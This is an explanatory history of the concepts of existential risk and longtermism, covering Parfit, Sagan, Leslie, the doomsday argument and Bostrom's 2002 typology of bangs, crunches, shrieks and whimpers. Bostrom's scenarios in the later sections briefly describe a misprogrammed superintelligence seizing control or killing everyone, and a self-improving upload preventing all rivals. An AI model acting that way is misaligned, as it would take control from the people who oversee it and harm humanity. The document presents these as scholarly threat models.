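# Existential risk and longtermism: how a concept became central to a movement

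## What do existential risk and longtermism mean?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002. Longtermism, a term coined about fifteen years later, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A person can take existential risk seriously without being a longtermist, and vice versa. Many people who study existential risk are also longtermists, for reasons that are as much historical as philosophical.

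### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Announcing his paper in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom described existential risks as "ways in which humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed". The second possibility is the unfamiliar one. If civilisation collapsed and the survivors could never rebuild it, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. People would go on living, perhaps for a very long time, but nearly everything humanity might have become would be out of reach. Extinction is therefore the narrower idea, and a writer who means only extinction does better to use that word.

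An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen, and the catastrophe is the event or outcome itself. Writers often use "existential risk" for both, which can make a sentence hard to interpret. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, cites a paper that assumes each pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that only one such pandemic in ten thousand carries any risk of extinction. But any global pandemic carries some risk, however small, so "risk" here presumably means "catastrophe".

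Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering any risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the examples of a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade. He calls such disasters "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from them, but adds that an endurable risk can still be unacceptable. Existential risks differ from other global catastrophic risks in the permanence of the harm more than in the number of deaths. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, while a tyranny that never ended could be one even if it killed far fewer.

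An existential catastrophe can also be gradual, and may not look like a catastrophe to the people living through it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a world that permanently gives up further technological progress, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has reached so far. According to Convergence Analysis, he compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the long-term loss may be enormous. Ord is vague about how much potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential, though he requires that most of it be gone and very little remain.

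### A movement and a moral view

Effective altruism is a movement, formed between about 2009 and 2012, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, say that the movement took a more substantial form when Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who want to give a significant part of their income to the charities that do most for wellbeing. At first its members concentrated on global poverty, especially tropical diseases such as malaria. Some then questioned whether this was the most effective use of the money, and the movement added factory farming and the far future to its causes. Effective altruists compare causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem is, and they have reached quite different answers about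 how to do the most good.

Longtermism is one of those answers, or the moral part of one. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, describe it as the view that people should be particularly concerned to ensure that the long-term future goes well. They also defend strong longtermism, the claim that in many situations the impact on the long-term future is the most important feature of what people do today. They think this holds even if "long-term" means everything more than a hundred years away. Its timescale sets longtermism apart from ordinary foresight. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, point out that familiar appeals for long-term planning on climate change or poverty cover decades, or perhaps a century. Longtermists take seriously the possibility that the right choice now depends on effects thousands or even millions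 of years away.

A donor who gives only to malaria charities can be an effective altruist without being a longtermist, and a longtermist need not belong to any movement. Longtermists also need not focus on existential risk. They might instead try to improve the long-term future by improving political institutions or changing people's values. And someone with no special interest in the distant future could still want to prevent extinction, if the chance of it this century is high enough to threaten people already alive.

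### Expected value

Most arguments that give existential risk priority rely on expected value. To find the expected value of a choice, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery ticket that offers a 1% chance of £300. The other 99% of the probability belongs to winning nothing, so the sum is:

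0.01 × £300 + 0.99 × £0 = £3

The £3 figure is roughly what the ticket would pay on average over a very large number of draws, though no buyer ever receives that amount. Someone guided by expected value alone would pay anything up to £3 for the ticket.

Greaves and colleagues then do the same arithmetic with future people. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, or ten million centuries. If humanity lasts that long, with ten billion people living in each century, there will be 10¹⁷ future people. They suppose the chance of lasting that long is just 0.1%. The expected number of future people is then at least 0.001 × 10¹⁷, or 100 trillion, which is more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

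The figure of 100 trillion is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast. On these assumptions, humanity fails to last the billion years in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the whole 100 trillion comes from the remaining case. The authors consider 0.1% cautious because they think it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure of failure. A reader might accept that and still doubt whether such a remote possibility should greatly influence present decisions.

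### Are more happy people better?

Converting a count of expected people into a measure of value requires a view about whether the existence of additional people makes the world better, and moral philosophers disagree about this.

If everyone in two possible worlds is equally happy, but one world has half as many people as the other, is the smaller world worse? The people "missing" from it never existed, so no one has been harmed.

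On the total view, other things equal, an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, including that of additional people. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit formulated a version that he called the Impersonal Total Principle, on which the best outcome has "the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living", in the wording given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*. If wellbeing can be put on a scale, a world of 200 people at level 10 has 2,000 units, twice as many as a world of 100 people at the same level. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, compares 100 people at level 10 with 200 people at level 5. Both total 1,000 units, so a larger population can make up for lower wellbeing per person. This leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that a sufficiently huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be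 better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Failing to create happy people is therefore no loss, and the smaller world is no worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this position in a slogan: "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) applies the same question to an extreme case. He imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone freely chooses to do so, nobody dies early, and human history ends when they have all died. Someone with a strict person-affecting view must say that nothing about this was bad. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, given what later generations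 could achieve over the next million or billion years.

His case against the strict principle rests on a smaller example. Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and live only to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't wait, she hasn't made things worse for her child, who is likely to have a life well worth living and would otherwise never have existed. If her choice still makes the outcome worse, then an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

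That is a serious problem for the strict principle, but it does not establish the total view. Clare has one child either way, so the example leaves open whether extra happy people are good in themselves. Parfit treats that as a harder question, on which some people are undecided.

The disagreement matters more for how bad human extinction would be than for whether it would be bad. A real extinction event, unlike Parfit's, would probably kill billions of people, and those deaths count on either view. But in a passage that Beard and Torres quote, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Peter Singer, writing with Matt Wage, say the deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing" about it, and that the absence of future generations would be worse. Someone who accepts the total view can agree, if future lives would be good on the whole, but someone with a strict person-affecting view has no reason to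 count the missing generations.

### From Parfit to the present

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave philosophers much of the vocabulary they still use for questions about future people.

Bostrom's paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, when he was in the philosophy department at Yale. It began as a presentation at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation interested in nanotechnology. Most of its first readers were transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Novelists and scientists had been writing about the end of humanity for well over a century, but Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, as a unified research field, from this paper.

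Bostrom established the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

Effective altruism grew alongside them after 2009. Its members had no prior commitment to transhumanism, and they brought money and recruits to a subject that had had little of either. Beard and Torres suggest that this influx was perhaps the movement's most significant contribution to the field. They are not neutral (Torres is a prominent critic of longtermism), but they give the movement a good deal of credit on this point.

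The view now called longtermism existed before its name. Until 2017 the usual description of its supporters was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction", a clumsy phrase that many listeners took to refer only to extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October of that year. Beard and Torres instead credit the word to Beckstead's earlier doctoral thesis. Beckstead did argue there that shaping the far future matters most, so he has a good claim to the idea, but MacAskill's dated recollection of proposing the term is better evidence of where the word came from. MacAskill first defined longtermism as the strong claim that effects on the very long-run future matter most. He later reserved the unqualified term for the milder claim that these effects are one key priority, partly because he expected more people to accept it.

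By 2018 Oxford had a Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists worked on how to influence the long-term future. In 2025 Oxford University Press published the 608-page collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, which includes supporters and critics of longtermism from philosophy, economics, law and several other disciplines.

Some of this happens to any successful academic idea, but much of it is unusual. Few definitions in moral philosophy attract research centres and donors or change people's career choices, and this one started in a small transhumanist journal, far from the centre of the discipline. How did it become the main concern of a funded movement?

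## What was written about human extinction before the term existed?

Stories about the end of the world are among the oldest we have, but in them people nearly always survive, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through a cycle of rebirth. The idea that humanity could die out from natural causes, completely and for good, is much newer. Beard and Torres call it a recent invention and give four reasons it came so late.

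### Why extinction was a late idea

Until around 1800, most naturalists did not believe that any species could die out. Medieval scholars took fossils for jokes of nature, rocks that happened to look like animals. The naturalist John Ray later saw that many fossils matched no known species. He insisted that those species must still be living in some unexplored region, according to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a Hear This Idea article based on an interview with a historian of ideas. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) made this much harder to believe by showing that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America came from mammoths and mastodons, large animals that nobody had ever seen alive.

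People who accepted that mammoths had died out could still suppose that humans were exempt, because they thought of humans as separate from the rest of nature. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published in 1859, undermined that belief. Religion was another obstacle to the idea of human extinction. Beard and Torres say that religious doctrines about the last days monopolised thinking about humanity's fate until the nineteenth century.

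Until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists also did not agree on anything that could end humanity soon. The one threat they did agree on was too remote to worry anybody in practice. The second law of thermodynamics, formulated in the early 1850s, implied that the sun would eventually burn out and leave the Earth frozen. Novelists and poets imagined nearer dangers. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville wrote about infertility in 1805 and Mary Shelley about a worldwide plague in 1826, and Lord Byron reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

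The historian Thomas Moynihan, who wrote *X-Risk* (2020) and was interviewed by Hear This Idea, dates the discovery earlier, to the Enlightenment. In his account, the main obstacle was the belief that value could not be destroyed. Aristotle thought people had developed and lost every art and science infinitely many times. Immanuel Kant was willing to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited. To someone who believed the universe was full of minds, human extinction would be a local loss.

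Moynihan also distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. A Last Judgement happens for a reason and reveals the meaning of history, whereas after an extinction the universe carries on. The Italian writer Giacomo Leopardi had the same contrast in mind when he imagined a world without people in which the rivers "aren't tired of flowing". Hear This Idea adds a less familiar influence, the mathematics of probability. Thomas Bayes's rule, published in the eighteenth century, gave later writers a way to estimate the probability of events that had never happened.

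*Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) begins with the Presocratic philosophers but gives more attention to the period after the Enlightenment, more than two thousand years later. The chapters grouped under "Existential Moods" cover, in order, early beginnings, entropy, "The Invention of Omnicide" (the killing of everyone), and threats from nature.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as having the idea of human extinction. If educated people only had to picture a world without humans and think it a tragedy, Moynihan is right to look to the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. If they also had to know of a cause that scientists took seriously and that might wipe out humanity within their lifetimes, the idea arrived with nuclear weapons. The later date better explains why extinction became a political subject, because scientists founded several institutions within twelve years of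 Hiroshima, whereas nobody had founded one in response to Byron's comet.

### From fallout to nuclear winter

During the development of the atomic bomb, some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though they soon dismissed the possibility. Radioactive fallout was a more lasting concern. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued the Russell-Einstein manifesto. They wrote that, according to the best authorities, "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race". The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and kept scientists on the two sides of the Cold War in contact. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits the conferences with laying essential groundwork for the nuclear test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

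The journalist Jonathan Schell brought the possibility of extinction to a general audience in *The Fate of the Earth*, published in *The New Yorker* in 1982. Some policymakers regarded such claims as unproved and thought it unwise to frighten the public when, in their view, nuclear weapons were needed to keep the peace.

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) thought that new research had made this attitude untenable. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from burning cities and dust from ground-level explosions would block sunlight and bring months of extreme cold. Most agriculture in the Northern Hemisphere would probably fail. Forty biologists who reviewed the results concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan estimated that the threshold for a climatic catastrophe was roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and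 the Soviet Union then had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them.

Some people had told Sagan that the deaths of several hundred million people and the death of everyone differed by only one order of magnitude, a factor of about ten. He objected that this counted only the people killed in the war. If extinction had to have a number, he said, he would include the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, an average lifetime of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. He did not state the size of the population, but his total implies about five billion, close to the number of people then alive:

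10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years = 100,000 successive lifetimes

100,000 × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

Sagan claimed that the stakes are "one million times greater" for extinction than for more modest nuclear wars, because an extinction would destroy a million lives for every one lost in a war that killed 500 million people.

Ten million years is a biologist's estimate, and later writers who allowed for a longer future or for the settlement of space calculated far larger totals. Besides the number of people, Sagan also mentioned the loss of culture and science, and the significance of the lives of ancestors who had contributed to a future that would no longer happen.

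He wanted nuclear arsenals cut to a small percentage of their existing size, and below any level that could set off the climatic effects. He also argued that a large first strike would be national suicide even if the other side never fired back, since the wind might carry the cold and dark to the attacker within days. He never calculated an expected value by multiplying his 500 trillion by a probability. He admitted that nobody could know whether the worst would happen, but thought it wise to plan for it when its probability was "not extremely small".

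### Parfit's three outcomes

A year after Sagan's article, Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* with a thought experiment. As Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* recounts, he asked readers how much worse each of these possibilities is than the one before it:

- the world stays at peace
- 99% of the people now alive die in a nuclear war
- everyone dies in a nuclear war

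Almost everyone would agree that peace is better than a war that kills 99% of people, and that such a war is better than one that kills everyone. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. In a world of five billion people, the 99% war would kill 4.95 billion, and the war that kills everyone would kill 50 million more. Counted in deaths, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second.

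Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. If 1% survive, they may eventually rebuild civilisation, and their descendants may live on for a very long time. If nobody survives, that future is lost too. Parfit did not use Sagan's estimate of future people, but on that estimate, killing the last 50 million people would prevent another 500 trillion lives. That is about 100,000 times the number of people killed in the 99% war.

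The argument depends on the survivors of the 99% war being able to rebuild. If they never could, that war would already have destroyed most of humanity's future, and the difference between it and extinction would be much smaller. The argument also depends on the view that the absence of future lives is a loss. On a strict person-affecting view it is not, and the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war.

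People who aren't utilitarians can also agree with Parfit. Someone who cares more about science, art or justice than about total happiness can also believe that the best of these lies in the future. Hear This Idea adds an argument from obligation to the dead, quoting Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. On that view, a generation that let humanity end would betray the many people who worked believing that others would continue what they had started. This argument is close to Sagan's remark about ancestors, and it doesn't depend on how many people would live in the future.

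Parfit's description of the destruction of mankind as "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes" goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick had said that letting humanity die out would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". He reasoned that if the aim is the greatest total happiness, and future lives would be happy on balance, then ending humanity removes more happiness than any other act could. Nobody had the means to end humanity when Sidgwick wrote, but several governments did by 1973, when the astronomer Ernst Öpik wrote about thousands of future generations that might "never behold the light of day". Parfit kept Sidgwick's judgement, turned it into a comparison, and applied it to something that could happen at any time.

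### Leslie's survey of threats

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie was the first of these writers to devote a whole philosophical book to extinction. In *The End of the World*, Leslie (1996) surveys the dangers, explains in one chapter why human history is worth prolonging, and defends at length a probabilistic argument for pessimism. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell, reproduces Leslie's list of threats. The list begins with familiar ones such as nuclear war, biological war, disease and the greenhouse effect. It then covers volcanic eruptions, asteroids, nearby exploding stars, and disasters from genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers, and includes "Something-we-know-not-what" in two places.

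Some entries were highly speculative. *The end is nigh*, an article Leslie (1996) published the month before the book, described how a future particle accelerator might disturb a field that fills all of space and create a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Leslie thought self-replicating nanomachines were probably two or three centuries away. He considered computers a nearer danger, mainly because they helped to control nuclear weapons, although he noted that some artificial intelligence researchers would welcome machines completely replacing humanity.

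Leslie included philosophy among the threats, though he said, only half joking, that the danger existed "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". He objected to theories that treat ethics as only a way of reducing conflict between whatever people happen to exist. He also rejected the argument that merely possible people have no right to be born, so a world without intelligent life would be no tragedy. The list of risks in his book includes negative utilitarianism, a family of views that give priority to reducing suffering and, in their strictest form, can favour having nobody left to suffer.

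Based on the survey alone, Leslie estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate". He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument.

### The doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie became its main champion. Bostrom illustrates it with two urns in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. One urn contains balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball from one of the urns, without knowing which, and it is number 7. If the two urns were equally likely before the draw, the probability that you chose the small one is now 99.999%, because a number as low as 7 is much less likely to come from the large one.

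Carter and Leslie reason about people in the same way. Roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far, so a person alive now has a birth rank of about 60 billion. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion. If you treat yourself as a random draw from that total, your chance of having your exact rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is the smaller number and 1 in 100 trillion if it is the larger. Your rank is therefore 500 times as likely if the total is the smaller number.

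Now suppose you began by giving the smaller total a probability of 5%, the same as Leslie's starting figure for extinction. By Bayes's rule, the odds of the smaller total against the larger become:

0.05 × 500 : 0.95 × 1 = 25 : 0.95

The calculation raises the probability of the smaller total to 25 ÷ 25.95, or about 96%, without using any facts about bombs, viruses or asteroids.

Leslie's revision from 5% to 40% was much milder than this example, multiplying the odds by about 13. One possible reason is that the argument weakens if the world is indeterministic, as he allows in *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999), because there may then be no settled fact yet about how many people will ever live. His article suggests a 40% risk, but in the book he put the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", a risk of 30%.

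Bracewell complained that after so much discussion of probability, Leslie simply reported what he felt inclined to believe. Leslie had declined to combine his separate estimates because the total risk cannot exceed 100%, but that is a problem only if the estimates are added. Two independent dangers that each have a 60% chance of killing everyone leave a survival probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and so a combined risk of 84%. Leslie could have done this calculation for his whole list, although the result would have been only as reliable as his guesses.

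The main objection to the doomsday argument is that it fails to count your existence as evidence. The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised it in 1992. If a world with 500 times as many people offers 500 times as many chances of being someone, your existence favours the larger total by a factor of 500. This exactly cancels the effect of your birth rank, and the probability of the smaller total returns to 5%. But anyone who reasons this way must favour theories with larger populations before looking at any other evidence.

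Bostrom rejects that assumption, so he cannot dismiss the doomsday argument so easily. But he points out that it doesn't show that extinction is likely to come soon, only that people should raise whatever risk they had previously assigned to it. He also thinks it fails for someone who is certain that there are other intelligent species. If a million civilisations will each have 200 billion members, and another million will each have 200 trillion, every one of them has exactly one member with your birth rank. Half of those two million people belong to small civilisations and half to large ones, so you can't infer from your rank which sort you live in.

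Philosophers still disagree about where the doomsday argument goes wrong, if it does. Mogensen (2020), in *Doomsday rings twice*, says that the Carter-Leslie version has a crucial flaw, but that a related argument, about how unlikely it is to be among the most important people in history, does not share it. Even without the doomsday argument, Leslie put the chance that humanity ends within five centuries at 5%. He also thought the danger could pass. In a passage that Mogensen quotes, Leslie called the next century and a half "a period of grave danger" and said that people who got through it would have an excellent chance of lasting for many millennia.

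### Lists of threats, but no general category

By 1996, much of what later writers needed was already in print. The science fiction author and biochemist Isaac Asimov had published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979, which Beard and Bronson describe as the first non-fiction book to classify the full range of possible existential catastrophes. Leslie had surveyed similar catastrophes and added probabilities and a moral argument. Sagan and Parfit had explained why killing everyone would be much worse than killing almost everyone.

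The manifesto, Schell and Sagan were all concerned with nuclear war. Sidgwick, Parfit and Leslie had a more general moral concern, but they wrote specifically about extinction. Parfit's example of a war that kills 99% of people comes close to a wider concept, since such a war would be nearly as bad as extinction if the survivors never recovered. These writers had no single term for both outcomes until Bostrom supplied one.

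## What did Bostrom's 2002 paper define?

Bostrom begins with risks in general. He describes each by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Leaving probability aside, he sorts risks into six types. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. He gives an example for five of the six types and marks the last with an X. All-out nuclear war, which he discusses a little later, could belong there:

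| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X: an existential risk, such as all-out nuclear war |

Bostrom uses "terminal" to cover more than death. His examples include a life sentence in prison or permanent, severe brain injury for one person, and permanent enslavement for a whole people. Applying the idea to all of humanity, he defines an existential risk as one with a possible outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of the definition includes outcomes that humanity would survive, as a person survives a life sentence.

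Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humanity". Under this definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an existential catastrophe, as long as our descendants had become another form of intelligent life and were flourishing.

### What was new

According to Beard and Torres, Bostrom differed from earlier writers in two ways. He treated all the threats together, whereas they had mostly studied particular ones. He also widened the focus from extinction and the collapse of civilisation to anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential.

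Asimov and Leslie had both already surveyed a wide range of dangers, so the claim about treating threats together needs some qualification. Bostrom calls Leslie's book "excellent" and cites it repeatedly. But Leslie listed ways for everyone to die, while Bostrom grouped causes by how much humanity would permanently lose, which put an asteroid impact in the same category as a world government that could never be overthrown. Once they were in one category, it made sense to ask how probable the whole category was and what governments should do about it.

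Including lost potential in the definition was the clearer innovation. Under that definition, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is a global endurable disaster if the survivors eventually rebuild, and an existential one if they never can.

Bostrom also had practical reasons for wanting a separate category. People have learned to manage floods, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened. The institutions and moral habits developed for other risks may therefore be unsuitable for existential ones. Reducing existential risk is also a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little of it.

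### A risk that turned out to be impossible

According to Bostrom, the first atomic bomb test was the first existential risk that humans created, because of the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk "that was present at the time".

He can say this because he uses "probability" in a subjective sense, as the best estimate someone could make with the knowledge available at the time. If you point a gun at a friend and pull the trigger without checking whether it is loaded, you have taken a terrible risk even if the chamber was empty. Bostrom prefers the subjective sense because people have to base their decisions on what they know. A good calculation can therefore remove an existential risk without changing anything in the physical world.

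Bostrom applies the same reasoning to nuclear war, which he counts as an existential risk because we can't be sure it wouldn't exterminate humanity. He doesn't apply this test literally. If he did, almost any disaster would qualify, since hardly anyone can be certain that a given disaster would leave humanity's potential intact. But he denies that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be an existential risk, and he leaves supervolcanoes and exploding stars off his list because they seem too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He must have some threshold in mind, but he never says what it is. It is therefore more useful to ask how probable a catastrophe is than whether something "is" an existential risk.

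### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, whose names were partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions mention "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced people who live much longer than we do and have much greater mental and physical abilities.

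A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom imagines a terrorist releasing an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before its victims fall ill, and then kills most of them. He mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox with 100% mortality. It even killed half of the vaccinated mice.

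In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never becomes posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after people had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, leaving the survivors without the resources to industrialise again. A crunch could also happen without a disaster if the inventions needed to become posthuman proved too difficult, a scenario Bostrom calls "technological arrest".

A shriek is a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". One of Bostrom's scenarios starts with an upload, a human mind copied onto a computer. The upload uses each gain in intelligence to improve itself further, and soon has enough power to stop anyone else from doing the same. The future then reflects the preferences of a single egoist.

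A whimper is a slower catastrophe in which a posthuman civilisation appears, then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition among digital minds. They could copy themselves almost instantly, so those that spent all their resources on growth would soon outnumber those that kept some for what he calls "hobbies", such as play. He warns that the most competitive activities might not involve consciousness at all. A society could tax the minds without hobbies to protect the others, but its untaxed neighbours would then outcompete it. He concludes that the only protection may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, which could be a democratic world government.

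The classes are based on outcomes, so one cause can appear in several of them. A badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) would cause a bang if it killed everyone, and a shriek if it took over and pursued faulty goals in a posthuman world.

Bostrom admits, without resolving the problem, that nobody can identify all the shrieks without first deciding what is desirable. Suppose that what matters most is for the people now alive to become posthuman themselves, which is close to a person-affecting view. A smooth transition in eighty years would then be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died by then. The delay itself would be the catastrophe, and the 150,000 deaths that he says occurred each day would be part of an existential disaster already under way.

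### The ranking and the 25% figure

Bostrom lists the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, starting with the most likely:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation, if we are living in one
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
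7. something unforeseen
8. a physics experiment that goes wrong
9. a naturally occurring disease
10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

Bostrom meant the order as a basis for discussion. Nanotechnology comes first because he expected people to learn how to build self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which could feed on organic matter and destroy the biosphere. Building them seemed considerably easier than defending against them. Unlike nuclear weapons, the robots would need no rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could look for.

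Almost all the risks near the top of Bostrom's list come from human activity. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so it seems unlikely that one will wipe them out in the next century or two. They have no such record of surviving new technologies. Bostrom thought crunches were much less probable than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

Bostrom also gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to set the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all four classes and has no time limit, so it isn't comparable with Leslie's 30% or 40% risk of extinction within five centuries. Bostrom added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were about 1%.

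Bostrom says the direct way to estimate the chance of success is to assign a probability to each disaster and subtract their total from one. This works only if the probabilities don't overlap, for example if each one is the chance that a particular disaster strikes before any other. Otherwise the total can exceed 100%, the problem that had deterred Leslie from combining his estimates. Bostrom never does this calculation, and gives only the rankings, supplemented by several indirect arguments.

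One of these starts from astronomers' failure to find any sign of life elsewhere. If life often arose on planets like ours and went on to colonise space, we would probably have noticed. At least one step between an Earth-like planet and a visible civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable. Bostrom calls this step the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, perhaps at the origin of the first self-copying molecules, in which case our ancestors were very lucky. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation that reaches our level fails soon afterwards. Finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and make a filter ahead of us more likely.

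Another argument is that our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than people think. Suppose that natural disasters sterilise 999 out of every 1,000 Earth-like planets before intelligent life can evolve. Anyone able to study the geological record must live on one of the planets that escaped, so they will find a long history of survival however dangerous the universe is.

Bostrom also suggests that people judge the future by stories. Films often show heroes defeating an invasion but rarely show everybody suddenly dying, so sudden extinction may seem more far-fetched than it is. He finds a further hint of a reason for pessimism in his own argument that we may be living in a simulation.

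The 25% figure is hard to derive from these arguments. Bostrom himself says that we can't learn very much from the Great Filter, given what biologists know about evolution, and that the evidence on how people misjudge risk is ambiguous. The point about survival removes a reason for confidence but doesn't show that the danger is high. The number is mainly a personal judgement about the technologies on his list, as his wording suggests.

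### What he wanted people to do

Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on "the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks". In a footnote he estimated that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research, but would make little difference if spent on world peace. Effective altruists later emphasized this kind of comparison. He wanted countries to share the cost of reducing existential risk, and thought many of the risks were impossible for one country to deal with alone. For example, if a single release of a self-replicating robot would be fatal, a ban that most countries obey would offer little protection.

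Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently block a feasible technology with large commercial value. Governments and researchers could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, that would mean promoting vaccines and delaying biological weapons.

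He applied the same reasoning to superintelligence and nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help people develop defences against destructive nanorobots, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He therefore thought it better for superintelligence to come early. This assumes, as he says, that people will have to face its dangers eventually. He didn't weigh the benefit against what people might gain from more time to prepare.

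Bostrom's most contentious proposal was that countries should be ready, as a last resort, to use pre-emptive force. He describes a case in which a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, reliable defences are much harder to build, and other laboratories are close behind. Most countries agree to restrict and monitor the technology, but a few refuse. Bostrom says this coalition should first put pressure on the countries that refuse, and threaten or use force if everything else fails. It could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because that "might itself be the end". He would count going ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, even if the country had attacked nobody. The coalition should use no more force than necessary, and perhaps compensate the country's people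 afterwards.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, compares Bostrom's argument for preventive action with the usual justifications for pre-emptive war and warns that people who take such action can become a danger themselves. Bostrom's example makes the decision easier than it would be in practice, because he stipulates that disaster is almost certain without intervention. A real government would have only a subjective estimate of the risk, and if it attacked, nobody could find out afterwards whether the disaster would have happened.

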